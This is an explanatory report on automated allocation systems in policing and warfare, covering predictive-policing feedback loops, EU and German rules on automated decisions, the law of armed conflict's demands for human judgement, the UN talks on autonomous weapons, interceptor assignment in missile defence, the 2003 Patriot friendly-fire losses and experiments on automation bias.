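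Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder version in which a district's chance of getting the patrol is proportional to its recorded crime. They modelled the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and returned, and the patrol goes to the district of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

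When the districts have equal crime rates, the first district's share settles at a random level that depends on the starting records. With starting records of 6 and 4, its share averages 60 percent, but the second district has about a one in four chance of ending up ahead. No one could tell from the data that the districts have the same crime rate. When the rates differ even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate. This happens, for example, when the chance of finding a crime per visit is 10 percent in one district and 11 percent in the other.

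Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback between patrols and forecasts, because they enter the records no matter where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. Dividing patrols in proportion to these estimates would send 56.7 percent to the district with more drug use. When the data included only crimes that police discovered, that district eventually got every patrol. When discoveries and residents' reports are weighted equally, their formula gives the district about 60 percent, which is still too high but much closer.

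The danger of a feedback loop therefore depends on the type of crime. Victims report many burglaries and car thefts, the crimes that the Los Angeles trial covered. For these, feedback may work in the opposite direction, since a patrol that deters burglars reduces the number of burglaries recorded in that box. The loop is most dangerous for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for them.

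Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover, with a larger share discarded in districts that patrols visit more often. Suppose that 60 percent of patrols go to the first district and find 6 of its 10 crimes. The police enter only 40 percent of these into the program, or 2.4 on average. The other patrols find 4 crimes in the second district, and the police enter 60 percent of them, which is also 2.4. The districts' recorded totals rise from 6 and 4 to 8.4 and 6.4, so the first district's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, and over time it approaches 50 percent.

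Police could apply this filter without changing the forecasting program. In simulations with PredPol's model, forecasts made with the filter fluctuated around the correct split. But the filter cannot help if every patrol goes to the first district, because police then discover no crimes in the second to enter into the program. So a police force would have to keep sending some patrols to places with low scores.

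The correction also assumes that discoveries and reports match the true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they do not. This assumption is doubtful. According to US government figures cited by The Markup, victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and an earlier official report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income victims. Filtering discoveries does not correct these differences. The simulations also covered only two districts at a time, whereas a city may have thousands of boxes, each with a very small chance of a visit.

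In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol's forecasts disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 US cities. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could differences in reporting or in crime itself. Whatever the cause, residents of those neighbourhoods would suffer most of the harm if the forecasts were wrong.

### European rules on police automation

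Article 11 of the EU Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to have a human intervene. Article 11(3) also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin.

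Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, police may not, for example, use a system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover a system that scores city districts by past crime to help police decide where to send patrols, unless the system uses a district's score to profile someone who lives there.

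The act also lists high-risk police uses, which are legal but subject to duties such as human oversight. The list covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim or an offender, lie detectors, tools that evaluate evidence, and profiling during investigations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* places forecasts of where and when crimes are likely outside the list if they do not profile individuals. It also leaves out programs that schedule patrol shifts, which it treats as purely administrative. On this reading, a European version of PredPol would be neither banned nor high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and such guidance could still change.

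The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under any of the act's prohibitions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the police list. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

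The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who operates them. The 2026 regulation left this exemption unchanged. An allocation program used only to guard a military base is therefore exempt, though national military directives may still restrict it. If a city police force adopts the same program for ordinary policing, the act applies.

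Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by machine only if a law permits this and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. An administrative act is a measure that settles an individual case and has direct legal effect outside the authority. A fee notice with a fixed tariff could qualify for full automation, but an order to leave a public square generally could not, because officers have discretion over whether to give it. The federal act does not govern most German police forces, which belong to the states, but many states have the same rule in their own procedure acts.

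### Is a patrol assignment a decision about a person?

The argument that these limits do not cover patrol assignments is that an assignment only directs officers to a place and imposes nothing on residents. It names no suspect, and an officer still has to decide whether to stop anyone. Under German law it is an internal instruction, so section 35a does not apply, even though choosing where to patrol involves wide discretion. Article 11 of the directive concerns decisions about people whose data the police process, and a box on the forecast map normally contains only a count of crimes.

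The case for "yes" starts with the words "significantly affects" in Article 11. Someone who lives in a high-scoring box may meet the police every day for weeks and face a much higher chance of being searched. In the countryside, a box might contain a single house, so its score is in effect a score for one family. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, on a similar rule in general data protection law, the EU Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even when a human takes the final step, if the lender draws strongly on the score.

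The better reading of the current rules is that a forecast used to send out an ordinary patrol is not an automated decision about a person. A credit score is about a particular applicant and can largely determine whether that person gets a loan, whereas a patrol may drive through the forecast area without speaking to anyone. This changes if officers have orders to check everyone in the area or treat a person's presence there as grounds for suspicion. The software's output then determines what happens to particular people, and an officer who carries out the check without making a separate judgement adds little protection.

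Human reviewers must do more than confirm the machine's output. In its 2022 *Ligue des droits humains* judgment on air passenger screening, the EU Court of Justice required staff to review each match individually, using objective criteria. By that standard, an officer who stops a driver in an area with a high forecast score would need a reason that concerns the driver and not just the area.

Moving the boundary of a search zone is closer to a decision about people than sending a patrol is. In the fuel depot example, the parked driver can be searched as soon as the software extends the zone. In Germany, an order that imposes duties on everyone in a defined area can be an administrative act even though it names nobody. If moving the boundary is such an act and officials have discretion over where it runs, section 35a would require an official to make the decision.

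## What the law of armed conflict requires a person to decide

In an armed conflict, the need for a human decision depends mainly on whether the decision is part of an attack, whereas in German administrative law it depends largely on whether officials have discretion. The central rules are Articles 57 and 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly governs conflicts between states. Neither article mentions machines, so lawyers must infer from their wording which tasks software may perform.

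### Moving forces, attacking and choosing a base

The duty of constant care, in Article 57(1), applies to all "military operations". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, these include all movements and manoeuvres that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. The duty therefore covers most allocation decisions in war, such as sending a convoy or repositioning a missile battery. But it does not specify what steps to take or who must take them.

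Article 57(2)(a) is more specific and applies only to attacks. It makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for verifying the target, choosing means and methods that limit civilian harm, and judging proportionality. Software cannot owe a legal duty, so an officer who plans an attack with a program's help still owes all three duties.

Two further duties extend beyond planners. Article 57(2)(b) requires that an unlawful attack be cancelled or suspended, which also binds a pilot who discovers on the approach that the target is civilian, regardless of the plan. Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

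Article 58 applies to each party as a potential target of attack. To the maximum extent feasible, a party must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, try to move civilians under its control away from such objectives, and take other necessary precautions to protect them. The article therefore covers where a force bases its equipment, even equipment that never fires.

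The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it, and Turkey is not a party either. Both are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. The ICRC's 2005 study of custom lists constant care and all the duties in Article 57(2) as customary in every type of armed conflict. It describes the duty to keep military objectives away from populated areas as customary between states but only "arguably" so in civil wars. According to a United Nations transcript of arms talks in September 2026, Turkey said that its support for a text on similar duties did not mean that it accepted them as settled custom.

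### Two radars and a bomb

Suppose software at an army headquarters assigns one radar to an empty hill, another to a site beside a hospital, and a bomb to a building that enemy officers are thought to use. The table shows which duties apply to the side using the software.

| Duty | Radar on the hill | Radar by the hospital | Bomb for the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care, Article 57(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
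| Protecting civilians near one's own military objectives, Article 58 | Yes, easily met | Yes, hard to meet | No, this binds the enemy |
| Verification, choice of means and proportionality, Article 57(2)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Cancellation and warning, Article 57(2)(b) and (c) | No | No | Yes |

For the radar on the hill, constant care mostly means checking that the hill is empty and that the convoy takes a safe route. A commander could set these conditions in advance and let the software choose among the sites that meet them.

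The hospital site is more difficult, because a program could choose it for a bad reason. Suppose the radar's coverage is worth 10 points from the hill and 9 from the hospital. The radar has a 60 percent chance of surviving the week on the hill but a 90 percent chance beside the hospital, because enemy pilots hesitate to bomb near patients. A program that multiplies coverage by survival scores the hill at 6 and the hospital at 8.1. Without the patients' protective effect, the hospital would score 5.4, and the program would choose the hill.

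Article 12 of the protocol forbids the use of medical units "in an attempt to shield" military objectives. It is unclear whether this covers the program's choice, since "attempt" suggests an intention and perhaps nobody at headquarters had one. Article 58 does not depend on intention, so the commander would still have to explain why the hill was not a feasible alternative. The simplest safeguard is to remove all sites near hospitals before the program runs. Subtracting points from those sites is weaker, because the program could still choose one that has very good coverage.

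Only the bomb assignment triggers the full set of duties. Someone has to verify that the building is a military objective. The assignment is also a choice of means, since a smaller bomb might spare the house next door. If an analyst verified the building on Monday and the officers left on Tuesday, a program that schedules the strike for Wednesday relies on an outdated verification.

### Can a machine do part of the legal work?

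The ICRC accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". An autonomous weapon selects its targets after someone activates it, so under the ICRC's approach the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. A user could perhaps judge this for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, but probably not for a week over a city.

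The ICRC (2026) proposed similar rules in an August working paper. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The building in the example would be off limits to such a weapon because it is a military objective only while enemy officers use it.

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reached a stricter conclusion in 2016, using an argument that resembles the German rule on discretion. They argued that people who hold power over others owe them fresh judgement in each case. In their view, an autonomous weapon cannot provide this because its designers and users have settled its response beforehand.

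The most detailed case against the ICRC's position comes from Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the possible target
2. assessing how reliable that information is
3. deciding what the target is in law
4. confirming that the object about to be hit is the object that was assessed.

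The argument depends most on the last task, which Sari calls individuation. Deciding in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute summary of the paper, Sari points out that it could be an ice-cream van. The treaty requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as particular objects, not categories. National manuals support this reading. Norway's, for example, requires those who plan an attack to locate "the right person".

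The Israeli-made Harpy shows how people and machines can divide these tasks. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area before it strikes. People decide that active enemy air defence radars are lawful targets, build a library of their signals, and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then searches for signals, compares them with the library, and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People complete the third task before launch, and the weapon performs the other three.

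The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, recognises targets by features learned from examples. Users can set a policy for when it may attack a secondary target. That policy is an allocation rule because it determines where the bomb goes if the first target is unavailable.

Sari raises three objections to the ICRC's view:

- Technical work and legal judgement are hard to separate. A weapon that compares a signal with a library is already gathering and assessing the information that Article 57 requires.
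- Nobody can finish verifying a target at activation, because the weapon has not yet found one.
- The ICRC itself says that attackers must keep checking information during an attack and that it is not enough to classify objects in advance. If the attack begins at activation, then only the machine can carry out these later checks.

Sari concludes that if people had to make every legal determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not.

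The ICRC's position is more workable than Sari suggests. A person can estimate in advance how often a Harpy will mistake another signal for an enemy radar, and decide whether that error rate is acceptable in a given area. The machine then applies this judgement without making one of its own. In this case the two sides disagree mainly about whether to call the machine's share "legal", and less about who does what.

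The gap is wider for proportionality, which requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Suppose a weapon finds a radar with a bus parked beside it. Sari describes three possible designs. The weapon could send its pictures to a person and wait, which takes time. It could weigh the harm itself, but Sari says it is widely agreed that current systems cannot do this. Or it could break off whenever an attack might harm civilians or damage their property, but it would then miss many lawful targets. Sari would in principle let a machine make such assessments once the technology allows it, but the ICRC would not.

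The dispute affects allocation most directly when software moves a weapon that is already active. Suppose an officer checks the shipping traffic and approves a weapon's two-hour search along one stretch of coast. Another weapon is then lost, and the software sends the first one 30 kilometres north to fill the gap. On the ICRC's view, the officer assessed only the original stretch, so a person has to assess the new area. On Sari's view, the software could make the move if the officer could predict how it would choose and account for the choice afterwards. But the risk to ships in the new area would still need assessing, which current systems cannot do. For now, both views therefore require a person to approve the new area unless the weapon can reliably break off an attack near civilians.

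How long such an approval lasts is unsettled. A 2021 SIPRI report, which Sari cites, treats as open both how far in advance people may make these assessments and whether they must update them after activation.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could settle some of these questions. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. A Group of Governmental Experts drafts the text, and the parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a proposal.

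The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), combined human judgement and control with limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements. Such limits could, for example, confine a weapon to attacking three radars in a 20-kilometre square within two hours.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, which covers a 2025 session, records that the United States objected to the central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because it was new, IHL did not require it and states understood it in different ways. The June 2026 draft kept the idea and added that the chain of command must include "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for them. The draft therefore left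 the dispute over delegation unresolved.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Tan Jingjing (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation into the last day of the talks. Citing documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, the *Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had several clauses removed in private. These clauses required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and required people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. At a meeting the following week, Austria also complained of late deletions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

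At the same meeting, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the report "a monumental result". He said it still required control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them. However, governments gave their own interpretations of the report. Turkey said that it created no new legal standards and did not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood it to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Turkey did not specify in its statement how wide the limits on this delegation may be.

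The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and only after that will states decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

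Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that its supporters must now pursue one elsewhere. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward. Until states adopt binding rules, armed forces remain subject to existing IHL and their own national rules. Neither contains an agreed limit on how long or how widely an autonomous weapon may search.

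### Does allocation software count as a weapon?

Most allocation software falls outside these talks. Paragraph 25 of the September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by its human operator. Software that sends out patrols or moves radars does not engage targets. A program that proposes strikes for an officer to approve is also outside the description, because the officer intervenes.

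Software connected directly to weapons is harder to classify. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari examines a late change of wording. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. This excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together in much looser combinations. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may process the data, and whichever launcher is free may fire, so the combination can change from one shot to the next.

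On a literal reading, a program that assigns targets to launchers could be part of an autonomous weapon if the launchers fire without further approval. It might then need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Sari says it is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. If an allocation program has an automatic mode that passes orders straight to armed drones, the program and the drones together might therefore meet the definition even while the customer uses the approval mode.

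Under another of the chair's clarifications, the definition covers systems that pick their own targets from a category, but not systems that attack only a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as a particular formation they have identified. For example, a system is choosing its own targets if a commander approves "any rocket launcher in the valley" and the system finds and attacks them. If the commander instead selects ten buildings and software decides which aircraft attacks each one, people have still chosen the targets.

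### The call for a moratorium on AI in targeting

Because the weapons talks leave out decision support, campaigners have raised it separately. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Under its proposal, the moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that the data are reliable, the systems are predictable and explainable, and they work at a speed and scale that their users can follow.

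The briefing gives three main reasons. Armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them. The systems speed up attacks so much that precautions become difficult or impossible. Users tend to defer to outputs whose errors they cannot see. As an example of speed, the briefing cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that the army presented in 2025 as cutting the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. It also cites reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven system with Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 campaign against Iran to identify priority targets and help select munitions.

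The argument about speed is the most persuasive of the three because it rests on existing law. Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot use time pressure as an excuse when its own choice of method created that pressure. If a program proposes 100 targets an hour to five reviewers, they have three minutes for each target. If the commander could have set the program to propose ten an hour, a thirty-minute check was feasible.

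One argument against a moratorium comes from the same article. If a program would have recognised a clinic that the analysts missed, a commander barred from using it is less able to verify the target. The phrase "any AI system" could cover such a program as well as one that nominates people to be killed, although Human Rights Watch itself says that different uses call for different responses. Outsiders cannot see which software a headquarters runs, so compliance would be hard to verify, and states that obeyed a moratorium might be at a disadvantage against those that did not. Governments that oppose new rules on autonomous weapons could also argue that the case for restrictions is weaker for decision support, where a person still approves each attack.

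The argument from the missed clinic holds only if the program finds more errors than it introduces under the conditions in which the force will use it. A force that has not tested this has no basis for claiming that the program protects civilians. But without testing, it is also hard to justify a ban on all such tools, including those that would pass. Requiring forces to test each tool before use and to allow a minimum time for human review would address most of Human Rights Watch's concerns with fewer drawbacks than a ban.

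Even a full moratorium would not cover most allocation software, because placing a radar or a patrol is not a targeting decision, even though it may endanger people nearby. The bomb assignment is a borderline case. If people had already approved the building as a target, the moratorium might not cover a program that selected only the bomb, although Article 57(2) requires precautions in that choice.

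## Assigning interceptors in air and missile defence

A ship's crew facing an incoming missile cannot give itself more time to decide, as a headquarters can by slowing the rate at which its software proposes targets. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that came over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship would arrive in 80 seconds. To stop it 6 kilometres out, an interceptor that needs 10 seconds to fly that far would have to leave within 50 seconds. If the radar and computer took the first 10 seconds to identify the object, the crew would have 40 seconds to decide.

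Deadlines like this led armed forces to automate air defence earlier than most other uses of force. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. As Sari describes it, the gun finds, evaluates and tracks a threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. Such systems have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, which made the automation easier to accept.

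Phalanx mainly defends the ship that carries it, so there is little to decide beyond the order in which it fires at targets. The American Patriot system and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, protect larger areas with a limited stock of interceptors, and their users also have to choose what to protect.

### From detection to launch

A typical engagement has six steps:

1. Radar detects an object, and a computer follows its track.
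2. The computer classifies the object by its speed, height and path. It also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.
3. If the object is a rocket or ballistic missile, the computer predicts where it will land.
4. The computer ranks the threats by what they could destroy and how soon.
5. It assigns interceptors to them.
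6. A launcher fires, either after a person approves or, in automatic mode, unless a person stops it.

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers show their conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen. The crew therefore works mainly from the computer's label for an object.

Predicting the impact point saves interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and left six others alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Iron Dome likewise ignores rockets heading for open ground. Misclassifying a target is more dangerous, because every later step depends on the classification.

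### Which interceptor for which threat?

The fifth step is known as the weapon-target assignment problem. Each threat i could destroy something worth Vᵢ. Each effector j, meaning anything that acts on a target, such as a gun, missile, jammer or interceptor drone, has a probability pᵢⱼ of stopping threat i. The aim is to minimise the expected loss

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ),

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if effector j goes to threat i and 0 if it does not. Each effector can go to only one threat. The product is the probability that every effector sent against threat i misses, assuming that the misses are independent.

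Suppose a battery has three interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a hit, and faces two threats worth 10 and 4.

| First threat | Second threat | Held back | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 × 0.008 + 4 = 4.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.04 = 2.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.8 |

The best assignment fires two interceptors at the first threat and one at the second. A program can find it by assigning interceptors one at a time, each to the threat where it saves the most. The first interceptor saves 8 points against the first threat, the second saves 3.2 against the second threat, and the third saves 1.6 as a second shot at the first threat.

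This shortcut always works if the interceptors are identical, but it can fail if they differ in range or accuracy. With 20 different interceptors and 10 threats, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign them all. In 1986, Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Programs for large battles usually compute good approximations instead.

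*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) distinguishes static versions of the problem, in which the values and probabilities stay fixed, from dynamic versions that reassign weapons between rounds. Reassignment can reduce losses considerably. Suppose that the battery has time to fire one interceptor at each threat, observe the results, and fire the third only if one of the first two misses. The expected loss falls to 0.16 × 2 + 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 6, or about 0.69, and there is a 64 percent chance that both shots hit and the third interceptor isn't needed. Earlier warning can therefore save both lives and interceptors, because it gives the battery time to fire in rounds.

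Researchers keep proposing new ways to calculate assignments. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), for example, proposes using a large language model for the dynamic version of the problem. People still have to supply the values, as they do for the duty officer's patrols.

### Who sets the values and the reserve?

Suppose the first missile in the example is heading for an air base and the second for a small town. A commander who values the base at 10 and the town at 4 uses the extra interceptor to defend the base. If the commander values the town above 10, the extra interceptor defends the town. If the commander values it below 0.4, all three interceptors defend the base.

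Keeping a reserve is also a policy choice. Holding back one interceptor raises the expected loss from 1.2 to 2.8, and the formula assigns no value to an unfired interceptor. A program that minimises the loss from the current attack will therefore fire every interceptor unless somebody instructs it to keep a reserve.

Holding back the interceptor makes sense if it is expected to save more later than the extra 1.6 in expected loss now. If another missile arrives with probability q, threatens something worth V, and no other interceptor is left, the reserve saves an expected 0.8 × q × V. This exceeds 1.6 when q × V is greater than 2. For a later target worth 10, q must be more than 20 percent, and for one worth 4, more than 50 percent. Estimating q requires judging the enemy's stocks and intentions, which a commander can do before an attack but hardly during one.

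Interceptors take so long to produce that the reserve matters for months, not just for the next wave. According to The Washington Times (2026), the European manufacturer MBDA needed 30 months to produce an Aster interceptor in 2025, down from 42 months in 2022. A commander could set a minimum stock in advance, such as eight missiles, and specify which sites justify going below it. The software could then assign the remaining missiles in seconds.

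### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode was not meant for routine use. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that its control logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles come too fast for a person to take part in every step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the army came to rely on it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned the army about this reliance in 1992 and later led its study of the friendly-fire losses.

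Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the plane as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The plane did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

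Decisions and faults far from the control station had made this mistake more likely. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The plane's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

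Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says it had about one minute and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the plane's path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says it had less than 10 seconds. They may have measured from different moments. In one minute, a crew with a good link to headquarters might have identified the plane, but in 10 seconds it could have done little except trust the label or hold fire.

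After this loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, but their launchers were kept on standby so they could not fire. In April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

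The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a somewhat different official finding, that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, human supervision failed to prevent the shootdown. The officer controlled the launchers but did not realise that changing their status would also authorise them to fire.

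The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But American units hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, killing three people.

The board found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. Air defence units also shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false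 missiles alongside the nine real ones. A classifier that is almost always right can therefore still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it recommends firing.

Training had made the problem worse. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an army briefing which found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley adds that the army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. Crews practised fixed drills more than judgement, although automation had left them mainly the cases that required judgement.

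The first response, after the F/A-18 loss, was to require Patriot batteries to get US Air Force authorisation for every engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles and in effect took Patriot out of action. There were no further launches in that campaign, so the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

The board recommended better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. The army later revised the software and tested a larger coordination centre to replace the two-person van crews that had run engagements. But during a 2006 test, Hawley's team still saw frequent lost tracks, broken network links and other conditions that could lead to friendly fire. By 2017, trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications, but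 their courses were not much longer than before.

### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

American forces have also lost aircraft to friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that three F-15s were lost this way in the early weeks. An F-16 crashed on 4 December, during Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. US Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot ejected and survived.

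It is too early to connect the F-16 loss with automation. Central Command's statement does not describe any role for an automated system, and the investigation is still open. Investigators would need to establish how the other aircraft identified the F-16, whether software supplied the label, and what the crew could have checked. Because crews misidentified aircraft long before computers were involved, the earlier F-15 losses are not evidence of a software failure either, unless investigators can establish the same facts about them.

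### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how often people in general accept a wrong label, something the Patriot investigations cannot show. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

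People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, so these figures don't show how often people made mistakes. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which matters for crews who face ambiguous radar tracks.

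*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured errors directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easy rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds, so the risk of switching to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong was roughly twice these rates. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI, the paper estimated that risk at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

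Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds. This figure is hard to interpret. If only half the rounds had correct advice, people would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many cases in which a participant's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

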